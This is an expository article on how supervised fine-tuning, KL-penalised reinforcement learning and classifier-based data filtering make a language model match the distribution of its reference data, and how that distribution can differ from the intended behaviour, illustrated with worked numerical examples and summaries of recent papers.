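# What training a model to match reference data assumes about that data

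## What it means to match a reference distribution

A large language model replies to a prompt by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of ordinary text. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes how it answers people. In much of post-training, developers collect answers they consider good, called the reference set, and reward the model for writing similar ones. Paid writers, volunteers or a stronger model may supply these answers. This approach is useful because experts in many fields can recognise a good answer at a glance but struggle to write a rule that scores one. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) gives this difficulty as its motivation.

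A model resembles the reference data, in the sense used here, when it gives answers with similar frequencies. If a model is asked the same question a thousand times, with the usual randomness left on, it will return many different answers, some far more often than others. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore treats a model as a probability distribution over texts. In the notation used here, π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x.

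The reference answers also come from a distribution, ρ(y|x), which describes the process that produced them, including its writers, instructions and filters. The reference set is a finite sample from ρ. A third distribution, ρ*(y|x), describes how the designers want the model to answer, but nobody has a dataset sampled from it. Most problems with matching come from treating ρ as though it were ρ*.

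This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the difference. The prompt is a factual question with a definite answer, and all replies to it fall into three kinds. Training begins from a frozen starting model, π0.

| Kind of answer | Intended (ρ*) | Reference (ρ) | Starting model (π0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Terse and correct | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

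The designers want four replies in ten to be terse, because many users need only the fact. The writers they hired leaned towards long answers, so the reference set is narrowed, with only half the terse answers it should have. It is also flawed, because one answer in ten is wrong.

Technical vocabulary can hide this gap. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) use "true human preference" for the distribution that an annotator's choices define, and they state that it does not mean a preference all humans share. In the notation above, this distribution is ρ.

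### Two meanings of "reference"

Papers in this area use "reference" for two nearly opposite things. Bou and colleagues write p_ref for the distribution behind the reference answers, which the model should move towards. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) uses the same symbol, and the phrase "reference distribution", for the model before alignment, and a penalty keeps the trained model from moving too far from it. Takahashi and colleagues also write p_ref for a frozen copy of the initial model. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses ρ for the demonstrations and π0 for the frozen model, though it still calls the frozen model the "reference policy". From here on, "reference" always means the data.

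### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

The density ratio ρ(y|x)/π(y|x) is the probability of an answer under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the model. A ratio above 1 means the model gives that answer less often than the reference distribution does. For the starting model, the ratio is 1.75 for full answers, 0.67 for terse ones and 0.33 for wrong ones.

Total variation (TV) adds up the disagreements and halves them:

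TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. Whatever event we pick, p and q disagree about how likely it is by at most this amount, and for at least one event they disagree by exactly this much. In the example, TV(ρ, ρ*) = ½(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2, so no type of answer, however one defines the type, is more than 20 percentage points too common or too rare in the reference distribution.

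The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Forward KL, KL(ρ‖π), averages over reference answers, so it penalizes the model for failing to produce them. Reverse KL, KL(π‖ρ), averages over the model's own answers, so it penalizes the model for producing answers the references lack. For the starting model, forward KL is 0.201 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) and reverse KL is 0.227. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), so a small KL in either direction guarantees a small TV.

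The support of a distribution is the set of answers to which it gives non-zero probability, {y : p(y|x) > 0}. When two distributions have different supports, the ratio of their probabilities can be infinite. The intended distribution gives wrong answers probability 0 and the reference distribution gives them 0.1, so ρ/ρ* is infinite there and so is KL(ρ‖ρ*), even though the TV is only 0.2.

All of these compare answers to a given prompt, whereas covariate shift concerns the prompts themselves. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a course on transfer learning, define it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p_deploy(x) ≠ p_train(x), while the distribution of outputs given an input stays fixed.

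### What supervised fine-tuning aims at

The commonest way to train on a reference set is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each reference answer token by token. Its loss is the average of −log π(y|x) over the reference answers. Since −log π equals −log ρ + log(ρ/π), averaging over answers from ρ gives

SFT loss = H(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)

where H(ρ), the entropy, measures how varied the reference answers are. Training cannot change H(ρ), so minimising the SFT loss means minimising forward KL from ρ to π. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, give a short proof. The identity is older than today's chat models: *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) derives it for behaviour cloning, the robotics practice of copying an expert's action in each situation.

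In the example, the starting model has an SFT loss of 1.003 nats, of which 0.802 is the data's entropy and 0.201 is the gap that training can close. An engineer sees only the total. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes that KL to the data distribution cannot be observed directly and that the cross-entropy loss is only an upper bound on it. A loss of 1.0 could therefore mean a poor match, or a perfect match to very varied data.

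Now consider a model that already answers exactly as intended, 0.6/0.4/0. Its SFT loss is infinite, because it gives no probability to an answer that the reference writers supply a tenth of the time. Jha and colleagues prove the general point: if the references put a share a of their answers in some region and the model puts a share b there, then

KL(ρ‖π) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

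which grows without limit as b goes to 0. With a = 0.1, a model that cuts its wrong answers to 1% pays at least 0.14 nats, and one that cuts them to 0.1% pays at least 0.37. The formula has no term for correctness. SFT fits how often the references do something, whatever that something is.

In some papers, the notation implies the best case. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses one symbol for both the source of the SFT answers and the optimal policy, which amounts to setting ρ = ρ*. In its main SFT runs, the source was a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with its incorrect answers removed. This is a sensible approximation of the optimal policy, but it is not the optimal policy itself.

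### What penalised reinforcement learning aims at

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes another route. The model generates its own answers, some scorer assigns each a reward r(x, y), and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Left alone, this objective is indifferent to frequencies. Korbak and colleagues show that its optimum puts all probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie, even when the reward is a perfect account of what people want. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

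maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π0), with y from π

where β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given drift. This objective also has a target distribution, the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π_β(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of π/π_β is log(π/π0) − r/β + log Z. Averaging this over the model's own answers and multiplying by −β gives the objective above minus the constant β log Z. So maximising penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL from π to this reward-tilted target.

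If a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, and β = 0.5, the tilted target is about 0.54/0.41/0.05. As β shrinks, the target approaches 0.57/0.43/0, which is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. The checker scores full and terse correct answers equally, so the ratio between them comes from π0. The target doesn't depend on any reference answer.

The reference set matters again when developers derive the reward from it. If r equals β·log(ρ/π0), the tilted target is exactly ρ. Developers can estimate such a ratio from samples with a density-ratio loss, or get the reward from a second model that learns to tell reference answers from generated ones. Both methods, like SFT, train the model toward the distribution the reference data came from.

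### Two sources of error

How far the finished model lies from the intended behaviour depends on two separate gaps. For any single answer, |π − ρ*| is at most |π − ρ| + |ρ − ρ*|. Summing over answers and halving gives

TV(π, ρ*) ≤ TV(π, ρ) + TV(ρ, ρ*)

The gap between the model and the reference distribution, TV(π, ρ), is a training error that more data, longer training and a larger model can all reduce. The gap between the reference and intended distributions, TV(ρ, ρ*), is fixed once the collectors decide how to gather answers, so collecting ten times as many from the same writers doesn't change it. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction in words, between choosing the wrong target and failing to approximate the chosen one.

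Convergence theorems concern only the training error, so they don't establish whether annotators preferred the right answers. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that their method is statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data the model converges to the distribution of preferred answers. The corresponding bound in Takahashi and colleagues falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, provided some setting of the model's weights can reproduce that distribution.

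Small reference sets also add noise. *The Coverage Principle* describes a case where a rare answer never appears in the data, so the best-fitting model gives it probability 0. With ten reference answers to the example prompt, there is a 35% chance that none is wrong, which would be lucky, and an 11% chance that none is terse.

In the limit of perfect training, π equals ρ and the error is exactly 0.2. The model answers wrongly one time in ten and tersely half as often as it should. Training to match ρ can also make a better model worse. Deleting the starting model's wrong answers gives 0.57/0.43/0, which is only 0.03 from the intended distribution and 0.23 from the reference distribution. Fine-tuning this model on the reference set until it matches would reduce the training error to zero and improve every loss curve, but it would increase the model's distance from the intended distribution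 from 0.03 to 0.2. Testing on held-out reference answers would not reveal this, because they also come from ρ.

### What matching takes for granted

Whether ρ is a good target, and whether a method can reach it, depends on conditions that training code seldom checks.

Most people think first of low contamination, which means that few of the reference answers come from outside the intended distribution. SFT assumes this strictly. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) observe that SFT sets a target probability of 1 for the token the writer used at each position and 0 for all others, which treats that token as ideal and as the only correct choice. A wrong reference answer violates the assumption that the writer's tokens are ideal.

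The "only" part fails when a question has several good answers. Coverage, or how much of the intended range of prompts and answers the set represents, then matters too. (*The Coverage Principle* uses the word more narrowly, for a property that predicts whether sampling many answers and keeping the best will work.) Coverage can matter more than cleanliness. In the example, deleting the wrong answers from the reference distribution reduces its distance to the intended one only from 0.2 to 0.18, while keeping them but restoring the proper balance of full and terse answers among the rest reduces it to 0.1. TV does not measure harm, though, and a designer might accept many missing terse answers to avoid one confident error.

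Shared support limits which answers the methods can reach. Takahashi and colleagues point out that preferred and non-preferred answers are likely to have different supports, which can make the ratio between their distributions diverge and destabilise training. Penalised RL has a related limit. Its tilted target multiplies π0, so an answer the starting model never gives keeps zero probability however large its reward. Real models seldom assign exactly zero probability, but an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will not turn up during training either.

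Some methods compare answers only through selected features, so they don't match anything those features omit. A judge that reads raw text may focus on verbosity or formatting, so Damani and colleagues instead give it a description of the properties they care about, such as the shape of a code edit. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also relies on features that the practitioner chooses. Suppose the only feature is length, and wrong answers are as long as full correct ones. The reference distribution is then 0.8 long and 0.2 short, and a model that gives long wrong answers 80% of the time and short answers otherwise matches it perfectly.

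Both sides of the comparison should use the same prompts. Takahashi and colleagues assume that their preferred and non-preferred answers share one prompt distribution, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* assumes the same of the expert and the model. In deployment, users' prompts must also roughly match the reference prompts. Reweighting the data by p_deploy(x)/p_train(x) can correct for moderate covariate shift, but Feng and Tian note that there is no general fix when the ratio is infinite, which happens when users send a kind of prompt the training data never contained.

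Finally, the demonstrator should state only facts that the model can recall. When a correct reference answer includes a fact the model never absorbed, SFT rewards the model for asserting something it can't recall. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured how common this is in 3,468 English exchanges from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced set of conversations. They asked the base model Qwen3-4B-Base five questions about each factual claim, twice each, and counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradiction. The model passed on 79.4% of the claims, so it could not reliably recall about a fifth of them. When they removed those claims and fine-tuned on the rest, the share of supported statements in the model's short biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. The model also declined 252 of the 500 biography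 requests, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning.

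## Deciding whether the model should match the reference answers or only do as well

Someone who asks a model for a program wants one that works, regardless of how often the reference programmers would have written that particular one. For this user, the reference answers are evidence of what a good answer looks like, and a model could serve them perfectly while giving answers in quite different proportions from ρ. But someone using a model to simulate an opinion poll needs its answers to occur in the same proportions as in ρ.

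To compare the two goals, suppose every answer has a reward r(x, y) between 0 and 1, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A model's value, V(π), is its average reward. The demonstrator, meaning whoever or whatever wrote the reference answers, has value V(ρ). A model does as well as the demonstrator if V(π) is at least V(ρ) − ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

### What a close match guarantees

A model that matches ρ also does as well as the demonstrator. For a single prompt, the gap in value is

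V(ρ) − V(π) = Σ r(y)(ρ(y) − π(y))

Answers that the model gives more often than the demonstrator contribute zero or less, so leaving them out can only raise the sum. For the remaining answers r is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total of ρ(y) − π(y) over answers the model gives too rarely. That total is exactly the total variation distance. Averaging over prompts gives

V(ρ) − V(π) ≤ TV(π, ρ)

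The bound holds for every reward between 0 and 1, including ones nobody has written down. A model within 0.05 of ρ loses at most 0.05 on each of correctness, politeness and any other quality scored in that range. This is the best argument for matching when the designers can't list everything they care about.

A model can score at least as well as the reference answers without being close to ρ. In the running example, with a reward of 1 for any correct answer, a perfect match to ρ scores 0.9, because the reference writers are wrong a tenth of the time. A model that always gives the full correct answer scores 1.0, while the starting model scores 0.7, yet both are at a TV of 0.3 from ρ. Distance from ρ limits how much worse than the reference a model can score, but it doesn't determine whether the model scores better or worse.

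The designers hoped for four terse replies in ten, so a model that always gives the full answer also isn't doing what they wanted. It still gets a perfect score because the reward counts only correctness. The choice of reward therefore matters more when the model isn't trained to match the reference answers.

### Two assumptions about what is simple

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a model should aim only to do as well as the reference answers. In their setting, the learner is given prompts, each with one demonstrated answer, but no rewards. They argue that supervised fine-tuning faces this problem in practice. A hard olympiad question has an enormous number of correct solutions, which differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and any one earns full marks.

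No method can generalise to new prompts without assuming something, and Joshi and colleagues contrast two assumptions:

- **The demonstrator is simple.** Its answer distribution belongs to a known list Π of candidate demonstrators, while the reward can be anything.
- **The rule for correctness is simple.** The reward belongs to a known list R of candidate rules, while the demonstrator can behave in any way at all.

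For homework answers, the first assumption requires a model of how particular students write, while the second requires only a model of what makes a solution correct. The results depend on the logarithm of each list's length, which is roughly a count of parameters. A scoring network with N parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32N) settings, so the base-2 logarithm of |R| is at most 32N.

If the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that it gives only answers with the highest possible reward, assuming a simple rule for which answers are correct is a weaker requirement than assuming a simple demonstrator. Any list of candidate demonstrators yields a list of rules that is no longer, because each candidate defines one rule, which counts an answer as correct if that candidate might give it. A list of rules can yield a much longer list of demonstrators, because a rule doesn't specify how the demonstrator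 divides its answers among the correct ones. For example, suppose there are ten prompts with three correct answers each, and the demonstrator chooses evenly among some nonempty subset of the correct answers to each prompt. There are seven possible subsets per prompt, so a single rule is compatible with 7^10, or about 282 million, demonstrators.

### What likelihood training guarantees

Supervised fine-tuning looks for the model that gives the reference answers the highest likelihood. If Π contains the demonstrator, this works. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most likely model in Π satisfies

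V(ρ) − V(π) ≤ 6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m, if the demonstrator is optimal

V(ρ) − V(π) ≤ √(6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m), for any demonstrator

With twelve million candidates and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 20. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 then takes 12,000 demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator and 1.2 million from an arbitrary one. Joshi and colleagues give a bound that interpolates between these two cases, of order √(Δ log|Π|/m) plus a term that shrinks almost as fast as 1/m. Δ is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible value, which is 0.1 in the running example.

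Flawed demonstrators require so much more data because of how likelihood training measures error. Training reduces the squared Hellinger distance between the model π and the demonstrator ρ, D² = Σ(√π(y) − √ρ(y))², at a rate of log|Π|/m. If the demonstrator never errs, ρ is 0 on every wrong answer, and each one adds (√π(y) − 0)² = π(y) to D², so the model's error rate is at most D². A model that errs 1% of the time has a D² of about 0.010 from a flawless demonstrator. If the demonstrator errs 10% of the time and the model 11%, the model is still one percentage point worse, but D² is only 0.00027 if they otherwise answer alike, about 38 times smaller. The two are then much harder to tell apart from samples, so training needs far more data to close the gap.

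This argument builds on *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which studied imitation over long sequences of decisions, such as a robot's movements or a text's tokens. Earlier analyses counted errors one step at a time. Because one error can lead an imitator into situations the data never covered, their bounds on lost reward included an extra factor of the sequence length. Foster and colleagues instead treated log-loss training as estimating the distribution of whole sequences. They bounded the D² between sequence distributions by 2 log(|Π|/δ)/m, then converted that distance into lost reward. If the total reward has a fixed range and the steps share one set of parameters, as in a language model, the resulting bound doesn't depend on the sequence length.

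They also showed that when the demonstrator's behaviour is random, their bound includes a slow, square-root term proportional to the standard deviation in reward that the demonstrator's own choices cause. They proved that no imitation method can avoid such a term in general. The term slows training only when the demonstrator mixes better answers with worse ones, not when a writer varies among equally good answers.

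All of this requires Π to contain the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the imitator the same network architecture as the expert. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not significantly increase the loss. The loss did rise with length on a small language task that involved closing nested brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings. When several hundred hired writers produce the reference answers, nobody can confirm that some setting of the model's weights reproduces their combined habits.

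### When the rule is simple and likelihood still fails

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and two candidate rules. Under the first rule only A is correct, and under the second both are. The first rule is the true one, and the demonstrator always gives A. Likelihood training searches over every model whose answers are all correct under at least one of the rules.

A model that maximizes the likelihood answers A to every prompt in the training data. Its answers to other prompts don't affect the likelihood, and the data never rule out that both A and B are acceptable. The model can therefore maximize the likelihood and still answer B to every new prompt. If only A is correct, then with 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally common prompts, such a model is right at most 1% of the time. The same failure can occur with any number of demonstrations if the set of prompts is large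 enough.

The weak point of this example is that a model that answers A everywhere has exactly the same likelihood. A real network that had seen a thousand As would probably answer A to the next prompt too, but the right answer would then come from the network's tendency to generalise, not from the training objective.

Joshi and colleagues give a second example without a tie. For a single prompt, an incorrect rule accepts 100 answers and the true rule accepts 101. The rules have only one answer in common, which the demonstrator always gives. Training chooses between two models, each of which spreads its probability evenly over the answers one rule accepts. The demonstrated answer has probability 1/100 under the incorrect rule's model and 1/101 under the true rule's model, so maximizing likelihood selects the wrong model at every sample size. That model is correct 1% of the time. This failure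 occurs because neither model always repeats the demonstrated answer, as an ordinary fine-tuned model could.

The two examples show that a simple rule for correctness isn't enough to make likelihood training safe, but they don't predict how fine-tuning will go on a real dataset. Matching the demonstrator can even be impossible when doing well is trivial. Suppose there are 2m equally common prompts, each with two possible answers, both correct, and the demonstrator always gives one arbitrarily chosen answer to each prompt. Any model scores 1.0 without training. But after m demonstrations, at least half of the prompts remain unseen, so no method can guarantee an average total variation distance from the demonstrator below 1/4.

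### A learner that needs only a simple rule

Joshi and colleagues describe a method that avoids these failures. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule, starting at 1, and handles the demonstrations one at a time:

1. For the next prompt, give the answer that has the most total weight among the rules accepting it.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to 0.
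3. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.
4. Leave the other weights alone.

Although the learner gets no feedback on whether its own answers are right, it makes at most log₂|R| mistakes if the demonstrations are always correct. By step 1, the rules that accept the learner's answer weigh at least as much in total as those that accept the demonstrated one. Rules that accept both contribute equally to the two totals, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds. The total weight therefore never exceeds its starting value, |R|. The true rule accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to 0, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which can't exceed |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|.

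With 1,024 candidate rules, that is at most 10 mistakes. A plain majority vote among the rules still consistent with the data is only guaranteed to make at most 1,023, and for some sets of 1,024 rules it makes at least 511. The difference comes from the doubling in step 3, which gives more weight to rules that are repeatedly outvoted.

To get a deployable model, the developer runs through the data once, saves the predictor from each step, and answers each new prompt with a randomly chosen one. The value gap is then of order log|R|/m if the demonstrator is optimal. A softer version of the update also works for flawed demonstrators, but at the slower rate √(Δ log|R|/m). *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) uses this technique to limit the number of mistakes a text generator makes.

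Nobody can yet run this learner at the scale of a language model. A direct implementation stores one weight per rule, so its memory and running time grow exponentially with the number of parameters in the scoring network. Joshi and colleagues did not test it on a language model, and they leave open which set of rules a developer should use. They hope for an approximation that needs less memory and time, and that alternates between finding a reward that separates the demonstrator from the model and improving the model against that reward. Training against a judge has a similar structure.

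The slow rate for flawed demonstrators comes from returning only one answer. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that the number of demonstrations needed to get within ε of the demonstrator must in general grow as 1/ε² with one answer, but only as 1/ε with two or more, scored by the best. In their simplest case, either A or B is correct and the demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that returns one answer has to work out which is slightly more common, and needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to get within 0.01 of the demonstrator. A learner that returns both doesn't need to work this out, because one of them is always correct. Returning both helps only if something downstream, such as a test suite or a patient user, can pick the better one.

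### When the frequencies are the goal

Joshi and colleagues allow that the distribution of answers might matter when people disagree, but argue that the model should then explain the disagreement rather than imitate some population. That makes sense for a conversation, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants a thousand simulated replies to a yes-or-no question on which the public splits 60 to 40. If the model always gives the more common answer, each reply is plausible on its own, but all thousand are the same.

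Current models are surprisingly bad at sampling outcomes with the right frequencies, even when the prompt states them. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. It gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The model could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters correctly, so the failure was in sampling from the distribution.

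A checker that scores one answer at a time can't correct this, because both heads and tails are valid. Arabi and colleagues instead sample 64 answers to a prompt and reward each one by

2 × (target probability of the answer − share of the other 63 that are the same)

Answers that are too rare get a positive reward and answers that are too common get a negative one. After training, the model's probability of heads fell to 4.1%, which is still eight times too high. The next test covered 100 distributions from five families absent from training. It measured excess TV, which is how much farther the model's samples are from the target than a perfect sampler's would be with the same number of draws.

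| Method | Median excess TV | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for under-produced answers | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Both kinds of training leave a large error on unfamiliar distributions, and supervised training also damages the model's other abilities. Results were much better on prompts closer to the training tasks. Reward training removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on new prompts about national opinion surveys and draws from an urn, but it lowered the knowledge test score by 2.1 points.

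In these tasks the prompt states the target, so the reference and intended distributions are the same. Real surveys are harder because the researcher has only a sample and wants the population's distribution. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) include a baseline that earlier work often left out, which is to use the small training sample as the prediction. They took small samples from five large surveys and treated each full survey as the truth. They measured error by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other.

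The training sample had an average error of 0.135. Prompting Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning gave an error of 0.808, far worse than using no model. Fine-tuning it to match the sample gave 0.121, slightly better than the sample, while the same approach with Llama3-8B gave 0.139, slightly worse. A model that matched the sample perfectly would have scored 0.135, because it would have copied the sample's noise along with its signal.

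Huang and colleagues' method begins with the same fine-tuning, then estimates how answers shift between groups that differ in one respect, such as rural and urban respondents. It pools those estimates over many pairs of groups and uses them to correct the results for groups with little data. The error for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.106, and the method needed 53% to 69% fewer real responses for similar accuracy. It assumes that each background trait shifts answers independently of the others, which will sometimes be false. The experiments measured error against the full surveys, so they can't show whether the people who answered those surveys resembled the public.

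Creative writing is a less clear case. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares ten models with human writers and finds that the human stories are consistently less similar to one another than the models' stories are. Damani and colleagues want a model's stories to be good individually and also close to the human distribution in features such as tone (only 10% of the human stories are ominous). Supervised fine-tuning on human stories had the right target but failed on both counts. The stories lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops, so they won fewer comparisons against human ones and moved further from the human feature distribution.

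A writer looking for ideas may not need a model's stories to have the same mix of traits as human stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) defines the task as producing a set of good stories for one prompt that differ in important narrative choices. Ten such stories could satisfy the writer even if five were ominous and human stories were ominous less often. This goal needs a reward for variety within the set, and matching the proportions in a reference set is only one way to get that variety.

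### Choosing a goal

A developer can choose by asking whether one good answer would satisfy the user, and whether anyone can check that an answer is good.

If both are true, as for code with a test suite or mathematics with a known result, the developer should use the reference answers only for initial training and then reward correctness. Continuing to train the model to match ρ would teach it the demonstrator's mistakes. But tests rarely cover everything. A program can pass them all and still be unreadable, and the reference answers may be the only evidence of what readable code looks like.

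The checker can be a trained model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a scorer on human preferences and then using reinforcement learning tends to beat fitting the model directly to the same preferences, even though the extra step can't add information. They proved that both routes reach the same solution under idealised conditions, including equally expressive scorers and models. They found the least evidence against the explanation that checking is often simpler than writing, so a checker can be learned from less data. If that is right, a learned checker offers little advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing one.

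Imitation is the reasonable fallback when one good answer would be enough but nobody can reliably check it, as with advice on an unusual legal question. The value bound limits how much worse the model can do than the demonstrator, so the demonstrator's error rate becomes the main concern. Showing the user two drafts may take less work than collecting a hundred times as many demonstrations.

When a single good answer isn't enough, the developer has to specify the population or kind of variety the answers should reflect, and evaluate the answers in batches. For a simulated poll, that means comparing the simulated frequencies with real responses held back from training, and checking whether the training sample alone would have been closer to those responses. A general assistant gets both kinds of request, so the developer has to choose separately for each type of prompt whether the model should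 match the reference answers or only do as well. The same model can be rewarded for passing a test suite when it writes code and for matching a target distribution when it simulates polls.

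## Building a reference set by resemblance to trusted examples

A developer who wants a model to match reference data rarely has enough of it. Experts may have checked a few thousand examples, while the web or a company's chat logs contain billions that nobody has sorted. Developers usually train a classifier on the checked examples and use it to find similar ones among the rest. Most of the published evidence comes from pretraining, where the examples are web documents rather than answers to prompts, but the mathematics is the same.

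The trusted set is the small checked collection, and the bulk is the large unsorted one. The developer selects examples from the bulk to form the reference set, so the selection rule determines ρ.

### The usual procedure

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard method, classifier-based quality filtering, in four steps:

1. Convert every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They use 384 numbers per document.
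2. Take equal numbers of trusted and bulk documents, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart.
3. Score each bulk document by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the trusted set.
4. Keep the highest-scoring fraction, k, and discard the rest.

GPT-3, Llama and PaLM were all trained on data selected with some version of this method. Their trusted examples were mostly Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. DCLM, a widely used public dataset, relies on a classifier whose trusted examples are mostly conversations with GPT-4.

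### What the score measures

Let t(d) be the probability of document d under the trusted distribution and b(d) its probability under the bulk distribution. Their density ratio is r(d) = t(d)/b(d), where r is a ratio and not a reward. Because the classifier sees equal numbers from each source, the best possible score is the fraction of copies of d that come from the trusted set:

s(d) = t(d) / (t(d) + b(d)) = r(d) / (r(d) + 1)

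This always rises with r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by density ratio. A document can score highly because it is common in the trusted set or because it is rare in the bulk. (Real classifiers only approximate the ratio, which is hard to estimate for text.)

Keeping the documents whose ratio is at least some threshold τ produces the distribution

f(d) = b(d)/Z if r(d) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

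where Z is the share of the bulk that survives. Since b(d) = t(d)/r(d), the first case can also be written as

f(d) = t(d) · (1/r(d)) / Z

So the filter reweights the trusted distribution. It gives documents below the threshold a weight of zero and those above it a weight proportional to 1/r, so of the documents it keeps, those most distinctive of the trusted set get the least weight.

In this made-up example, there are three types of document and the developer keeps those with a ratio of at least 1:

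| Type | Trusted | Bulk | Ratio r | Best score | After filtering | After resampling by r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| News reports | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Forum posts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

The filter keeps 40% of the bulk. It removes all forum posts, although they make up a fifth of the trusted set, and raises the share of news reports from 30% to 75%. The total variation distance to the trusted distribution rises from 0.4 before filtering to 0.45 after, and a stricter filter that keeps only explanations raises it to 0.5. The last column shows the result of instead drawing bulk documents with probability proportional to r, which recovers the trusted distribution exactly because b(d)·r(d) = t(d).

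Whether the missing forum posts matter depends on why they were in the trusted set. If they are junk that the curators overlooked, the intended distribution is 0.625/0.375/0. The filtered data are 0.375 away from it, the bulk data 0.6 and the resampled data 0.2, so filtering helps but resampling helps more. But if the curators included forum posts to teach the model informal writing, the filter has removed text they wanted.

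### Better test scores, worse match

Nait Saada and colleagues found the same divergence in real data. Their bulk was RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, and they trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered versions of it. They compared several trusted sets:

- **OpenOrca:** 3 million AI-written answers to instructions.
- **OpenHermes and ELI5:** 240,000 AI-written examples combined with 325,000 explanations from Reddit.
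- **KnowledgePile:** 1 million knowledge-rich documents.
- **openwebmath:** 6.3 million mathematical web pages.
- **ARC-Easy:** about 2,250 school science questions, from the benchmark that also served as the main test.

Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was openwebmath, where accuracy fell again at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected documents were too specialised.

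By contrast, the models' loss on the trusted set fell at first and then rose as k shrank, for every trusted set except ARC-Easy, and was often lowest at a large k. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered bulk. Like the SFT loss, this loss equals a KL divergence plus a constant, and the divergence is KL(t‖f) if the model fits its training data perfectly. A rising loss therefore suggests that the filtered data are moving away from the trusted distribution, although a small model's imperfect fit also contributes to its loss.

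To find out which trusted documents were responsible for the U-shaped loss curve, the researchers scored KnowledgePile with its own classifier and split it into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. The U-shaped curve is the average of these opposite trends. The highest-scoring tenths were also closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space, which explains how test accuracy could improve while the match to the trusted set got worse.

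Nait Saada and colleagues infer that filtering works by removing bad documents, including bad ones in the trusted set, since trusted documents that resemble noisy web text are likely to be noisy themselves. That is plausible, but accuracy on a science test can't establish it. A well-written conversation about cooking would also resemble ordinary web text, and removing it wouldn't lower the science score.

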